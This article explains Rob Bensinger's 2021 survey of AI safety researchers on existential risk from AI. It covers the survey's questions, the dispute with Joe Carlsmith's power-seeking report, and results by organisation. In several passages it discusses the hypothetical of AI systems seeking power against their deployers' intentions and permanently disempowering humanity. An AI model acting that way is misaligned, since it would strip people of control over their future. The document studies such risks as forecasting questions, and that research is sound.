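# Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of AI safety researchers on existential risk

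## Why the survey was run and who was asked

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. Question 1 asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity does too little technical AI safety research. Question 2 asked how likely the same outcome is because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Forty-four people replied. Bensinger (2021) reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* that the median answer was 20% for Question 1 and 30% for Question 2, and that individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

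Both questions concern existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically reduces the potential value of its future. Examples include extinction and, possibly, a world in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems.

The words "could have had" are hard to define precisely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) adopts Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, then lists the difficulties with it in a long footnote. If potential means the best future still open to us, a permanent dictatorship doesn't destroy it, since the dictators could always choose to build a wonderful world, however unlikely they are to do so. If it means the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought would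 count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves the matter open and invites readers to use a definition they prefer.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can match people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. For a later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) defined AGI as systems that are better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Bensinger used the term in his notes to the questions without defining it.

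Technical AI safety research is about how to make highly capable AI systems produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes. It doesn't include work on laws, treaties or the conduct of AI companies, although some of the people who received the survey did that kind of work.

### The dispute over low estimates

The survey grew out of a forecast that Bensinger wrote in September 2017, after discussing it with a researcher he trusted outside MIRI. The forecast covered AI safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), OpenAI and DeepMind. Bensinger expected at least 80% of them to give more than a 10% probability that the future will permanently lose a drastic part of its value because researchers leave at least one technical problem in AI safety unsolved. The forecast was about what these researchers believed, so one could check it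 by asking them, even if they were all wrong about AI.

He had reason to bring it up again on 28 April 2021, when Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted a draft of his report to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. In the draft, Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%.

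Carlsmith reached that number by breaking the case for worry into six premises and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, accurately represent what gaining power would do for those plans, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (65%). The second is that people will have strong incentives to build such systems (80%). The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy (40%). The product of these three is about 21%. The last three premises are that some deployed systems will seek power and cause enormous damage, that the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless, and that this will amount to an existential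 catastrophe. Including them lowers the figure to about 5%. Carlsmith was unsure of the result, and said in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) that low-end and high-end inputs moved it anywhere between 0.1% and 40%.

On 30 April, Bensinger objected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate implied 95% confidence that disaster would not happen, which he thought was far too confident. The world looked to him like one headed for such a catastrophe unless something surprising prevented it, and he asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate if the present evidence did not. He gave no overall probability of his own, but he did give a conditional one. He expected an existential catastrophe with more than 95% probability if the first systems able to match top scientists in two unrelated hard sciences were about as opaque as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language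 model, and nothing had upended the world order by then.

He was also suspicious of the method, because multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give a low number for almost anything. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and every extra step lowers the product. Six steps at 80% each, for example, come to 26%. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had written about this as the "multiple-stage fallacy".

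Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with Bensinger about how much confidence a low estimate implies. He replied that an AI system outmanoeuvring humans and permanently disempowering them is a very specific event, and that most events that specific never happen, so a 5% estimate is a less bold claim than a 95% one. As he read the argument for expecting disaster, it requires several separate things to go wrong.

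Carlsmith had already added an appendix with fewer premises to guard against the fallacy. He granted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, but doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, his estimate would only double to about 10%, still far from Bensinger's outlook. He expected most of the disagreement to be about the probabilities of the premises themselves, which seems right, since an objection to multiplying does not help decide whether the third premise deserves 40% or 90%.

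Bensinger's wider complaint was that people in effective altruism habitually published numbers that were too low. He gave examples:

- In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, had "at least" a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Readers learned the lower bound and nothing about the upper one.
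- In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next 100 years at between 1% and 10%.
- In 2019 Christiano drafted an essay on how AI might go wrong in terms that led journalists to think he considered a sudden or violent takeover unlikely.

Bensinger repeated his 2017 forecast that more than 80% of specialists would put the risk above 10%. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had left most of the field outside its range of credible opinion without telling its readers. He accepted that AI is hard to forecast, but thought this was a reason for a wider range. He blamed the range on a fear of sounding alarmist, and compared this with experts who played down their worries in the first weeks of COVID-19. Comparing his forecast with the charity's range is a little unfair, because the range covered a century and the forecast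 had no deadline. A researcher who expected AGI to take more than a century could consistently accept the charity's range and still put the overall risk above 10%.

Carlsmith gave two replies, the first about expertise. He wrote that Bensinger's picture of what safety researchers outside MIRI believed was in some tension with his own evidence, and that he had consulted a number of these specialists while writing his report. He also did not think their agreement would carry as much weight as a consensus among climate scientists. He would have moved towards a higher estimate if the experts had been as numerous and established as those working on climate change, with models of similar quality, or if they had a record of predicting this type of catastrophe decades ahead. AI safety had neither, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field.

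He did want more public data. The estimates he thought of were Ord's 10% by 2100, a median of 5% with no date from a survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, and 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 from a 2008 FHI survey. He added that new data would ideally separate the factors behind each person's number. Bensinger's two questions would do this only to a small extent.

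Carlsmith's other answer concerned the direction of error. He agreed that someone deciding what to work on should, out of caution, pay attention to the higher estimates. But he said that a best guess differs from a cautious planning figure, and that a writer can inflate a guess to be cautious just as easily as shrink it to look respectable. He had tried to do neither. In a note added to the report in May 2022, he moved his own estimate in Bensinger's direction, to above 10%.

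About six hours after Bensinger repeated the forecast, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked whether he still stood by it and, if so, whether he wanted to bet. They would first have to agree on who counted as an AI safety researcher. Shah thought the forecast had been wrong in 2017 too, though he was less sure of that and saw no easy way to bet on it. The next day Bensinger wrote that the two were exchanging e-mails and might test the forecast with a survey, which he had been considering for a while. The survey went out on 3 May, and the replies did not support the forecast.

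### The people who received it

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team, who were his colleagues, and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. He also asked a representative at each of OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to send the survey to everyone in the organisation who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past.

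MIRI is a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since long before most of the other organisations existed. Its president, Nate Soares, expects that AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). FHI was a research institute at the University of Oxford, which closed it in April 2024. CHAI is an academic centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The companies OpenAI and DeepMind were building advanced AI systems and still are, though DeepMind merged with Google's Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave grants, some of them for work on AI risk, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Carlsmith had left a few weeks before to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as he says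 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

People moved between these organisations. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an article on the effective altruism movement's website, mentions several key researchers who had gone from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI by 2016. It puts total AI safety spending in 2015 at $3.3 million. So the survey went to much of a small field whose members often knew one another, and many would have known Bensinger or his views.

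Bensinger first planned to ask only Question 1, and only of technical safety researchers at the five organisations in the 2017 forecast. Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy and people who worked on strategy and forecasting. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also advised on the draft, proposed something like Question 2. Bensinger adopted both suggestions and later called them good. Christiano and Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, also commented on the phrasing, though Bensinger did not adopt everything his advisers proposed. It helps the survey's credibility that two of them publicly disagreed with him within days of its launch, Shah on 30 April and Christiano on 3 May.

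Because the survey was mailed more widely, its recipients no longer matched the people the forecast was about, so anyone testing the forecast has to pick out the relevant replies. Two tick-boxes help with this. Respondents could mark that they had done a lot of technical AI safety research, a lot of governance research or strategy analysis about advanced AI, or both. Those who ticked the second box are the strategy researchers. Respondents could also name their organisation, but only 27 of the 44 did.

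The survey was open for 23 days, from 3 to 26 May. Some people didn't receive it until 17 May because the representatives took time to pass it on. The delay seems to have had little effect on the response rate, which, among those who named an organisation, was about 30% for people who got the survey at the start and about 28% for those who got it last.

Of an estimated 117 people asked, 44 replied, a response rate of about 38%. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory that might have been off by one or two. FHI's representative deliberately sent the survey to a broad group, including five to eight people who might not have belonged in it; excluding all eight would raise the overall rate to about 40%. The OpenAI count is less certain. Barnes posted the survey in a Slack channel with 85 members, told them to answer only if they fitted Bensinger's description, and then guessed how many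 fitted it. If the true total was within ten of 117, the response rate was between about 35% and 41%.

Bensinger waited a few days after the survey closed before releasing the answers. On 28 May he published only the questions and the method, in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), so that readers could guess the results first. He posted the results on 1 June with an anonymised spreadsheet, and said that he didn't plan to analyse them himself but that anyone else was welcome to. Less than two hours later, Shah linked to the results in the thread where he had offered the bet.

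## What the two questions asked

In both questions, Bensinger asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of a particular cause. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in Question 1 and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in Question 2. Neither question had a deadline, so a catastrophe several centuries away counted as much as one in 2030. Respondents could answer with a probability or with odds. Of the 44 respondents, 26 added comments, many about what the questions meant.

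Bensinger attached three notes. Note A defined technical AI safety research as work aimed at reliably beneficial outcomes. This is broader than getting AI systems to obey, so it could include technical work on stopping people from misusing an obedient system.

In Note B, Bensinger asked respondents to answer Question 1 by comparing the future with a world as similar to ours as possible, except that humanity puts a huge effort into technical AI safety. His example used whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running a human mind on a computer. It allows ten thousand top researchers, well managed and coordinated, to work together on technical AI safety for 200 subjective years, or two million researcher-years in total, well before anyone builds AGI. Subjective years are years as the emulated researchers experience them, and could take much less calendar time on fast computers.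 The example assumes that the technology changes nothing else about the world.

Bensinger also ruled out comparison with a world in which God suddenly hands humanity a perfect program. Almost any future looks drastically worse than perfection, so readers could learn little about research from such answers. Respondents who thought that the ten thousand researchers would do about as well as God could treat the two comparisons as equivalent.

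In Note C, Bensinger explained that he was asking both questions in case the answers came out very different. He gave the example of someone who thinks misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its deployers did not intend, would still be a large risk after a huge research effort. That person would give a lower answer to Question 1 than to Question 2. Bensinger gave no example of the opposite pattern, which may have nudged some people towards a higher answer to Question 2.

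### The comparison world

Several respondents found it hard to imagine so much research with nothing else changing. One, who answered 25% and 30%, reasoned that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such a project must also be willing to accept less competitive and less efficient AI systems, which seemed enough to remove the vast majority of the risk. Another, who answered 20% to both questions, expected a world with that much technical work to also have far more work on governance and ethics, and did not know how to account for that.

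Michael Aird, a researcher who forecast the results in the comments on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, had a similar doubt. He thought the ten thousand researchers would notice fairly early that the biggest remaining problems were not technical, and would turn to moral philosophy, political science and AI governance. He also thought that if someone told them to stick to technical safety, they would do the other work anyway and make it look technical. His own answer to Question 1 was 2.5% before he read Note B and 4% afterwards.

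One OpenAI respondent's answer to Question 1 also depended on whether the researchers would build the AGI themselves. The respondent answered 15% to Question 1 and 30% to Question 2, assuming the researchers would only hand over a blueprint, which the builders might not follow. If the researchers instead spent the 200 years building the first system, the respondent's answer to Question 1 would rise to about the same as the answer to Question 2.

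A more hopeful scenario leads to a higher probability of catastrophe because Question 1 is about how much the missing research would have helped. Someone who expects disaster without the research, but thinks the research would solve everything, gives a high answer. Someone who expects disaster either way gives a low one, because our future would be no worse than the comparison world's. A low answer can therefore come from an optimist or from someone who thinks the problem is hopeless.

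One MIRI respondent, who answered 50% to Question 1, departed from the comparison as written by imagining alignment research going "much better" than it actually does, rather than an ideal effort by a whole civilisation.

### How the two answers fit together

Let S be an existential catastrophe that the research in Note B would have prevented, and let M be one that happens because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended. Question 1 asks for P(S), the probability of S, and Question 2 asks for P(M). Many catastrophes would be both. If a company deploys a system that seizes power against its wishes, and better research would have prevented this, the event belongs to S and to M. When we subtract one answer from the other, this shared part cancels:

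P(M) − P(S) = P(M without S) − P(S without M)

The following illustration uses invented numbers for one imaginary respondent.

| | M happens | M does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S happens | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| S does not happen | 30% | 45% | 75% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

This person answers 25% to Question 1 and 50% to Question 2. The 25-point gap is the 30% for M alone minus the 5% for S alone.

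Adding the two answers gives 75%, which is too high because it counts the shared 20% twice. The chance of at least one of S and M is 55%. A real respondent answered 96% and 98%, which add up to 194%. We also can't tell the size of the overlap from the answers alone. If someone answered 25% and 50%, the chance of at least one could be anything from 50% (if every S is also an M) to 75% (if the two never coincide).

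Neither answer is a person's total estimate of existential risk from AI. The 45% in the table covers every future without S or M, and some of those could still be terrible because of AI. For example, a dictator might use a perfectly obedient system to take permanent control of the world. This is not M, since the system does what its deployer intends, and it is S only if technical research would have stopped it. Aird made the same point about aligned AI, adding that people might misuse it in morally horrible ways that most of them are happy with. He put total existential risk from AI at very roughly 7%, compared with his 4% for Question 1.

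### Why people gave two different answers

In Bensinger's spreadsheet, 29 of the 43 respondents who gave point answers gave a higher answer to Question 2 than to Question 1, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a lower answer to Question 2. The median difference was 5 percentage points in favour of Question 2, though 12 people put Question 2 at least 20 points higher. Among the five who put Question 2 lower, the largest difference was 10 points.

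If the 29 were consistent, they all thought that even after a huge research effort, AI could cause a catastrophe by not doing what its deployers intended. Respondents gave several reasons in their comments. One, who answered 10% and 12%, pointed out that the people who build AGI might ignore the research. Another, who answered 20% and 50%, thought work on deployment was really important and did not count it as technical research.

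A respondent with a larger gap, 26% and 66%, listed three possibilities. Whoever builds the first transformative AI might apply a known solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always make systems less capable, so that competition pushes developers towards unsafe ones. Or alignment might be impossible. Research would not prevent the catastrophe in any of these cases, so all three raise only the answer to Question 2. The largest gap came from someone who answered 20% and 90%. This respondent thought that technical safety research was necessary but that humanity also needed a major effort on many other things. Their answer to Question 1 was the median, but their answer to Question 2 was among the most pessimistic in the survey.

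The five who gave a higher answer to Question 1 were thinking of catastrophes that research could prevent but that misaligned AI did not cause. One, who answered 10% and 5%, thought a truly massive effort might find technical ways to fix coordination failures, and mentioned nuclear war and climate change as results of such failures. The 10% therefore includes some risks that have little to do with AI, but the respondent did not really know what probability to give them and felt that the 5% was better grounded. Another, who answered 73% and 70%, was thinking of other problems with AI that have technical solutions. A third, who answered 98% and 96%, left a little room for a future in which people deliberately save a small amount of value, though far less than full alignment would have brought.

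Respondents differed on which questions covered a scenario where some researchers learn how to make AI safe, but the people building it don't know or don't care. The respondent who answered 10% and 12% gave this scenario as a reason for answering Question 2 higher. Another, who answered 68% and 63%, found the wording ambiguous and counted such cases under Question 1 as well. Note B seems to support leaving them out of Question 1 if the builders in the comparison world would also ignore the research, because our future would then be no worse than that world's.

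Question 2 did not specify its own world to compare the future with, and respondents chose different ones. One who answered 60% and 80% asked whether that world was one where AI systems somehow do what their deployers want or one where humanity makes a serious effort to solve alignment, and chose the first. Another asked whether "wanted/intended" referred to people's current values or to the values they would hold after reflection.

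These choices could change an answer a lot. One strategy researcher answered 10% to Question 1 and 50% to Question 2, but worried that much of the 50% was "somewhat vacuous". Getting close to the best possible future might require advanced AI that does what we want. If so, a world where nobody ever builds such AI would fall far short of that future, and one could blame this on AI systems not doing what people wanted, even though no system had gone wrong. On the most plausible narrow reading of Question 2, the researcher's answer would be more like 15%.

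One respondent answered 48% to Question 1 and 56% to Question 2, taking Question 2 to be about AI systems doing things that are bad for the future. Taken literally, Question 2 is about AI systems disobeying their deployers, which can help when the deployers have bad intentions. On that reading, the respondent would answer 38%, which is lower than their answer to Question 1.

If we use that literal answer, and also let the OpenAI respondent's researchers build the AGI themselves, the count changes from 29 higher, nine equal and five lower to 27, ten and six. The direction of the difference holds up fairly well, but the size of any one person's gap is much less reliable. The respondent who answered 68% and 63% wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a different mood, could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Both answers would probably move together, which is another reason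 to trust the direction more than the size. Equal answers may not reflect much thought either, as one of the people who answered 10% to both admitted to not thinking too hard about how the questions differed.

A reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research where Bensinger also posted the results, suspected a more serious misunderstanding. Some answers were so high that the reader wondered whether respondents had estimated the chance of catastrophe assuming that research falls short or that AI is misaligned. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI systems will not do what their deployers intend, and a 90% chance that this would ruin the future if it happened. That person should answer 36% to Question 2, but would answer 90% if they misread it this way.

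Another reader replied that they knew at least one person working on long-term AI risk who held an estimate that high. They did not know whether that person had taken the survey, but expected the people who gave the high answers meant them. The comment from the respondent who answered 98% and 96% supports this, because they discussed possible worlds where S happens and M does not. Someone who had simply assumed M would have no reason to do that. The respondent who answered 96% and 98% left no comment, and neither did another who answered 92% to both, so a misreading is harder to rule out for them.

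### How much worse is "drastically less"?

Bensinger did not say how large a loss of future value had to be to count. Linch Zhang, who read the results but was not a technical safety or strategy researcher, could not tell whether to measure the loss in relative or absolute terms. A future 99.9% as good as possible sounds excellent, but the missing 0.1% is astronomically large if the total possible value is.

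Bensinger answered that he meant a large relative loss. He thought this was clear from the word "overall" and from the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI", which every respondent could see. An absolute standard would also be far too broad. As he understood it, the expansion of the universe puts hundreds of thousands more stars out of reach each day that humanity delays settling space, so almost any small delay would count as an enormous loss.

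Zhang then asked how large a relative loss had to be to count as drastic. Some people who care about the long-term future might call 90% of the possible value a success, and some respondents might have taken "drastically" to mean a loss of at least 30% or 50%. Zhang would have preferred the survey to state a percentage, or to ask what fraction of the future's value people expected humanity to lose. Bensinger agreed that he would probably have stated a percentage. He thought a 10% loss was enough to be an existential catastrophe, and that a 0.1% loss would be very bad but fall just short of one.

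Aird thought this threshold was unusually low. He quoted Ord, who sets no exact threshold but counts a loss as existential only if it leaves "very little" of humanity's potential. In an earlier post for Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group, Aird had proposed explicitly defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential. He would call a smaller permanent loss a "non-existential trajectory change", which could still be important.

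Bensinger replied that in that case perhaps it was good that he had kept his non-standard definition out of the survey, since the respondents' views were probably closer to Ord's. He also looked up a 2012 paper by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term existential risk, and concluded that Bostrom's view was similar to Ord's. He still found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future's value was not an existential catastrophe. In his experience, distinguishing a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss was useful much more often than distinguishing it from a 90% loss.

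Philosophers have not settled on a number since. One definition that Greaves (2023) considers in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more expected value than some large fraction of what immediate, painless human extinction would destroy. She accepts that the fraction is vague or arbitrary, because the concept is too, and suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable, both well above Bensinger's 10%.

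The threshold may not have mattered for many respondents. Bensinger had left it vague partly because many AGI catastrophes would be so extreme that any sensible threshold would include them. If AGI failure almost always destroys 98% or more of the future's value, it makes no difference whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. But some respondents counted less extreme outcomes. One, who answered 15% and 50%, included in Question 2 the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to satisfy faithfully. In that case, the best an AI could do would be to shape those preferences into something arbitrary and satisfy the result. The respondent doubted that this was a central example of a drastic loss.

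The person who answered 20% to both questions found "drastically less" confusing because it could describe either a wrecked world or a future far better than the present that could have been drastically better still. The respondent would have given a lower number for the first alone and a higher one for the second, and chose 20% to "split the difference".

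## What the respondents answered

The mean answer was about 30% for Question 1 and 40% for Question 2, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Bensinger published these figures in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, along with a test of his 2017 forecast. Most of the other counts, ranges and group medians below come from calculations on his anonymised spreadsheet. These calculations cover 43 of the 44 respondents, because one person gave ranges instead of single probabilities.

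### The overall spread

Answers ran from 1.9% to 98% for Question 1 and from 2% to 98% for Question 2. The middle half of the answers ran from about 10% to 49% for Question 1 and from about 15% to 62% for Question 2. The most common answer to Question 1 was 10%, which ten people gave. Eleven people answered 50% or more to Question 1, and 18 did to Question 2.

The means are higher than the medians because most answers are near the bottom of the scale and a minority are close to the top. Those high answers raise the mean, but the median would be the same if they were only slightly above it. If the three people who answered above 90% to Question 1 had said 50% instead, the mean would fall from 30% to about 27% and the median would stay at 20%. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent believed, though the answers are so scattered that no single number represents them well.

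The lowest answers, 1.9% and 2%, came from someone at OpenAI who put the chance of humans achieving AGI at about 94% and expected it to go well. Doubt about whether anyone will ever build AGI therefore does not explain these two answers, though it could in principle explain some of the disagreement among respondents.

The respondent who gave ranges answered 10% to 50% for Question 1 and 10% to 90% for Question 2, and called this a "conscientious semi-objection". They said their probabilities were very unstable but seemed to stay within these ranges in practice. They felt that something "pathological" was happening when they tried to answer. They were much happier saying that AI risk was one of the most valuable problems to work on, and that the people working on it should assume nobody else will turn up to solve it. They thought numerical estimates might be critical for choosing between causes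 but unhelpful to the people trying to solve the problem directly.

Leaving this person out hardly affects the results. The median for Question 1 stays at 20% and the median for Question 2 is at most 32.5%, wherever in the two ranges we place their answers.

Other respondents may also have had ranges in mind, but the form asked for one probability or odds. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) asked older Americans for their chance of developing dementia, then asked whether the number was exact and, if it wasn't, let them replace it with a range. Nearly half gave a range, typically about 20 percentage points wide, and a sizeable share of those ranges did not include the person's first answer. AI researchers may be more used to giving probabilities than the general public is, but they were answering a harder question.

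### Affiliation and type of work

The table groups the answers by declared affiliation. Nobody named DeepMind.

| Declared affiliation | People | Question 1 mean | Question 1 range | Question 2 mean | Question 2 range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 26–98% | 80% | 66–98% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 8–50% | 27% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 1.9–25% | 21% | 2–30% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 5–25% | 35% | 6–50% |
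| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 10–68% | 39% | 15–63% |
| None declared | 16 | 33% | 3–92% | 45% | 3–95% |

Everyone who named MIRI answered 66% or higher to Question 2, which was above every answer from people who named another organisation. Five people who named no organisation also answered above 66%, and some of them could have worked at MIRI. On Question 1, two people at FHI and one at CHAI gave higher answers than the least worried person at MIRI.

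The CHAI means are close to meaningless. The 39% for Question 1 is the average of only two answers, 10% and 68%. The other groups are small too, and their members disagreed a lot. At FHI, the largest, five of the ten answered 10% to Question 1, while two answered 48% and 50%. Even at MIRI, where everyone thought the risk was high, one person's answer to Question 1 was nearly four times another's. Knowing where someone worked would help in guessing their answer, mainly if they worked at MIRI, but the guess could still be far off.

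Answers also seem to depend on the type of work respondents did. The 26 who ticked only technical safety research had median answers of 22.5% and 35%, while the ten who ticked only governance or strategy had medians of 12% and 16.5%. Respondents from MIRI account for a little of this gap, because four of the 26 named MIRI and none of the ten did. Without those four, the technical medians fall to 20% and 30%, which are still well above the medians for governance and strategy.

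However, ten strategy researchers are too few for a stable median. Six of them answered 18% or less to Question 2, and the other four answered 50% or more. If the one who said 15% had said 50%, the group's median would have risen from 16.5% to 34%, almost the same as the technical group's. The comparison on Question 1 is more reliable, since nine of the ten answered 20% or less. The tenth answered 80%, and the technical researchers' answers ranged from 1.9% to 96%.

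Respondents used their own judgement about which boxes to tick. Two people ticked both and six ticked neither. One of the six wasn't sure what counted as "a lot" of technical research, so left the box empty. The respondent who gave ranges ticked both but was "grading on a curve" because so little research of either kind existed.

### Testing the 2017 forecast

Bensinger had forecast that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk above 10%. He tested this with Question 1, which he thought was reasonably close to the original claim. Nineteen respondents named one of the five organisations and ticked at least one of the two research boxes. Eleven of them (58%) answered above 10%, so the forecast, which required at least 16, was wrong.

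The forecast also fails if we count the group differently. Without the strategy researchers, whom the original forecast arguably did not cover, 10 of 15 respondents (67%) answered above 10%. Some people who named no organisation may also have belonged in the group. Even if we add only those who ticked a research box and answered above 10%, plus the person who gave ranges, the share reaches just 22 of 30, or 73%.

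Much of the support for the forecast came from Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI. All five MIRI respondents gave answers above 10%, compared with 6 of the other 14, so the forecast described respondents outside MIRI poorly.

Bensinger himself reported that the results were a "far cry" from what he had predicted. He suspected that views in the field had shifted since 2017, which would partly excuse his original forecast, but the survey can't be used to check this because nobody had asked these people in 2017. Such a shift also wouldn't excuse his repeating the forecast days before the survey went out. He accepted that he should have hedged more.

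The forecast would look much better if it had said "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%". Five of the 19 respondents answered exactly 10%, so 16 of the 19 (84%) would have met the condition, an increase of 26 points. The difference is this large because the threshold fell on a number that people like to give.

People often round their probabilities. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari's *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018) studied answers that older Americans gave between 2002 and 2014 to dozens of questions about their health, money and the economy. The answers bunched heavily at multiples of 5 and 10. The economists used each person's answers across many questions to infer how coarsely that person rounded, then replaced each answer with the range of probabilities it could represent. If someone rounds to the nearest 5, for example, an answer of 10% could mean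 anything from 7.5% to 12.5%.

Bensinger's respondents seem to have rounded their answers, as 32 of the 43 answers to Question 1 are multiples of 5. Each person gave only two answers, so we can't say how coarsely any of them rounded. One of the five who answered exactly 10% gave 12% for Question 2, so that person did not round everything to the nearest 5. For the other four, we can't really tell whether they believed the probability was slightly above or slightly below 10%.

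Rounding makes the 58% less exact but does little to support the forecast. The total would reach 16 of 19 only if all five respondents who answered 10% believed the risk was higher and rounded down. If each was equally likely to have rounded up or down, the chance of that is 1 in 32. If one of them believed 9% and rounded up, the total would be at most 15 of 19, or 79%.

Changing the threshold after seeing the answers also makes the test unfair, since we could just as easily change it in the other direction. With a threshold of "more than 15%", only 9 of the 19 answers meet it. The original wording also mattered to Bensinger's complaint that 80,000 Hours, with its range of 1% to 10%, had left out most specialists' views, because an answer of exactly 10% lies inside that range. Eight of the 19 answers fall within the range and 11 above it, so he was right, but only narrowly, that most were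 higher. Among the 14 from outside MIRI, most were not.

A better argument for Bensinger is that Question 1 may have been too narrow to test his forecast. The forecast covered disasters from any technical problem that researchers fail to solve, including unsolvable ones. Question 1 leaves out unsolvable problems because they would ruin the comparison world too. On Question 2, which includes them, 15 of the 19 respondents (79%) answered above 10%, as did 12 of the 15 (80%) who had ticked the technical box. But Question 2 also covers disasters that happen because AI developers ignore a solution that researchers have found, which the forecast did not, and Bensinger had chosen Question 1 as the test. The fairest verdict is that his forecast was wrong as stated, although about four in five of these researchers did see more than a 10% risk from AI systems that don't do what their deployers intend.

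### What readers expected

When Bensinger published the questions ahead of the results, he hoped readers would sketch the whole distribution they expected. Some wanted a quicker way to predict, so he added six prediction tools to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, two for a reader's own answers and four for the means and medians. Six readers made a total of 20 forecasts of the means and medians. Fourteen were too low, four were too high and two were right to the nearest percentage point.

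The forecasts were furthest off on Question 1, where the true median was 20%. Five of the six readers predicted a median between 5% and 15%, and the sixth predicted 64%. One of the six, William Kiely, had answered 20% himself but expected the respondents' median to be 10%. He later couldn't remember why he had thought they would be less worried than he was.

Aird based his forecast on a guess that a quarter of the respondents would be from MIRI and that their mean for Question 1 would be 40%, with a mean of 7% and a median of 5% for everyone else. This led him to an overall mean of 14% and a median of 6%. The actual mean was 70% for MIRI respondents and about 19% for people who named another organisation. (Bensinger told him that the latter group's median was 10%, but the spreadsheet gives 12.5%.) Aird's forecast was too low because he underestimated how worried both groups were. If anything,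 he overestimated MIRI's share, since only 19% of those who named an organisation named MIRI.

Another reader who commented on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* forecast each organisation's mean answer to both questions. No respondent named DeepMind, and all ten forecasts for the other organisations were too low. The closest was 11% for OpenAI on Question 1, against an actual mean of 13%, and the furthest off was 8% for Open Philanthropy on Question 2, against 35%. The reader attributed the errors to being relatively optimistic about AI risk. The respondents were less worried than Bensinger had forecast, but most of these readers had expected them to be even less worried.

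### How firm the answers were

At least ten of the 26 people who left comments described their numbers as rough, unstable or quickly made. One had spent about three minutes on the question, after many days thinking about related ones. Another, who answered 25% and 35%, had not worked on AI for about four years and was giving an overall impression. The respondent who answered 20% and 90% called the numbers "a bit made-up". Someone at FHI who answered 20% and 40% felt too uncertain for people to take the numbers seriously. A strategy researcher who answered 10% and 50% had some ways of viewing the problem that put both probabilities below 10% and others that put them much higher, but no settled method for combining them.

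Some respondents were less tentative. The OpenAI respondent with the lowest answers took those numbers "quite seriously". Another person at OpenAI, who answered 10% and 30%, had been thinking about similar questions for years. Their numbers had barely changed in the last two years, and they wondered whether they should look for evidence that could change them.

Respondents could also give the same number while expecting very different futures. One FHI respondent answered 50% to both questions and described a future in which governments copy human-like AI researchers to speed up science. The dangers were that individuals might misuse powerful AI early on, and that a happiness drug might leave humanity content to live like monks. The MIRI respondent who imagined alignment research going much better also answered 50% to Question 1. Yudkowsky later made a similar complaint about "p(doom)", the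 informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to disaster. In remarks reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025), he said that people with the same number can have wildly different models of what will happen, and that most lack the training to express such a number meaningfully. The post itself recommends that most people give a range. One commenter defended single numbers because they are clear and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. The answers to Questions 1 and 2 would indeed have been much harder to compare if everyone had replied in words.

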